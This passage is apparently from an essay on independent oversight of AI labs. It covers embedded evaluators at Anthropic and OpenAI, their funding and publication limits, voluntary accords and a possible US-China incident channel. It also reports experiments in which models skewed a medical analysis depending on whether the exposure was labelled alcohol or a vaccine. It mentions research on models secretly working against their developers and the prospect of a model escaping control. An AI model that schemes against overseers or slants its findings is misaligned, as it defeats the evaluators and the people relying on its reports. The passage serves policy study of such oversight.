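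In September Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, the team has six members, with company computers and office space. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

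These publication terms are much better than those the Gujarat auditors had under their old system. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who writes a harsh report may wonder whether the company will invite it back, even if the contract allows it to publish. METR also has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, for example, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

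Evaluators' funding also varies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab with which they do other significant business. Under Anthropic's own conditions for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Nonprofits that fund their own evaluations don't depend on the lab's money, though their donors may also have views about AI.

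According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that national banks in the United States pay fees to a federal regulator, which decides whom to send. That system is close to the Gujarat reform, with its central pool and assigned auditors, and AI has nothing like it yet.

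OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's terms are the most fully described. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and may explain publicly what limits they worked under. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that the two organisations must agree which models, periods and questions Apollo may examine, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence published with them, although it has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable.

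That last limit matters most for readers with opposite views. A sceptic who sees Apollo's alarming conclusion without the evidence has to decide how far to trust Apollo, and so does a worried reader who sees a reassuring one. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Altman's promise was evidence that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful. If Mowshowitz is right, the pilot is weaker evidence of this.

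Some of OpenAI's pilots resemble repeat measurements. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI runs on models after training. According to Infobae, Transluce also expects to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses those results when it decides whether to release a model. A trigger agreement would need to give an outsider a say in that decision.

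ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed the accord in September 2026 and promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, whom the companies choose themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a finding can withdraw without breaking the law, though it risks embarrassment.

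Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. A law can stop a company from declining an audit, but the conflict of interest remains if the company still hires the auditor. Gujarat's worthless audits were compulsory too. To copy Gujarat's reform, a legislature would have to let a public body assign auditors, collect the fees and order repeat tests.

No legislature has authority over both the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that Beijing described the talks in its own terms. An incident channel could eventually supply triggers for a pause, such as a model escaping its developer's control. But if each government decides which of its own incidents to report, the one with more to lose from a pause can report fewer. The two countries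 would need inspectors whom both accept, or signs that each can observe without the other's permission.

### AI systems as neutral analysts

An AI system might seem a better judge if every human expert has a stake. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the use of language models in a dispute between psychologists about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

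The researchers didn't compare this with a collaboration that used no AI, so the experiments alone may have produced the agreement. They also had a question that two experiments could address. The language models organised the argument, and the scientists judged the results.

Eddie Yang's experiments of August 2026 suggest that letting an AI system do the judging is riskier. In one version of his medical task, an exposure caused cancer, but an analyst could hide the harm by adjusting for things that happened after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with that mistake in 6% of runs when the exposure was called alcohol and in 66% when it was called a vaccine. When Yang built data in which the exposure was harmless, the model never made the mistake under either label.

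Another agent, GLM-5.2, found harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of vaccine runs. When Yang gave it more precise instructions, the vaccine figure rose to 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less affected by the label. Its yes-or-no conclusions didn't depend on the label in the medical and geopolitical tasks, though they did to some extent in the election fraud task. Yang therefore thinks better design may reduce the problem.

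None of his tasks concerned the dangers of AI, a subject on which an AI analyst is in an awkward position. The company that trained it has a stake in the answer and might have unintentionally influenced its views on the company's products. The people who choose the analyst can also choose among models, much as a Gujarat factory could choose its auditor.

AI systems have an advantage over human experts because anyone can rerun them on the same evidence with a different label. Before two rivals let an agent score a safety test, they could give it the same results under one company's name, under the other's and under no name, and reject it if its verdict changed. They could also tell it in some runs that a positive finding would trigger a pause, and reject it if that changed the verdict. An agent that passed could still make the same mistake every time, so the rivals would also need to test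 it on cases where they already knew the answer.
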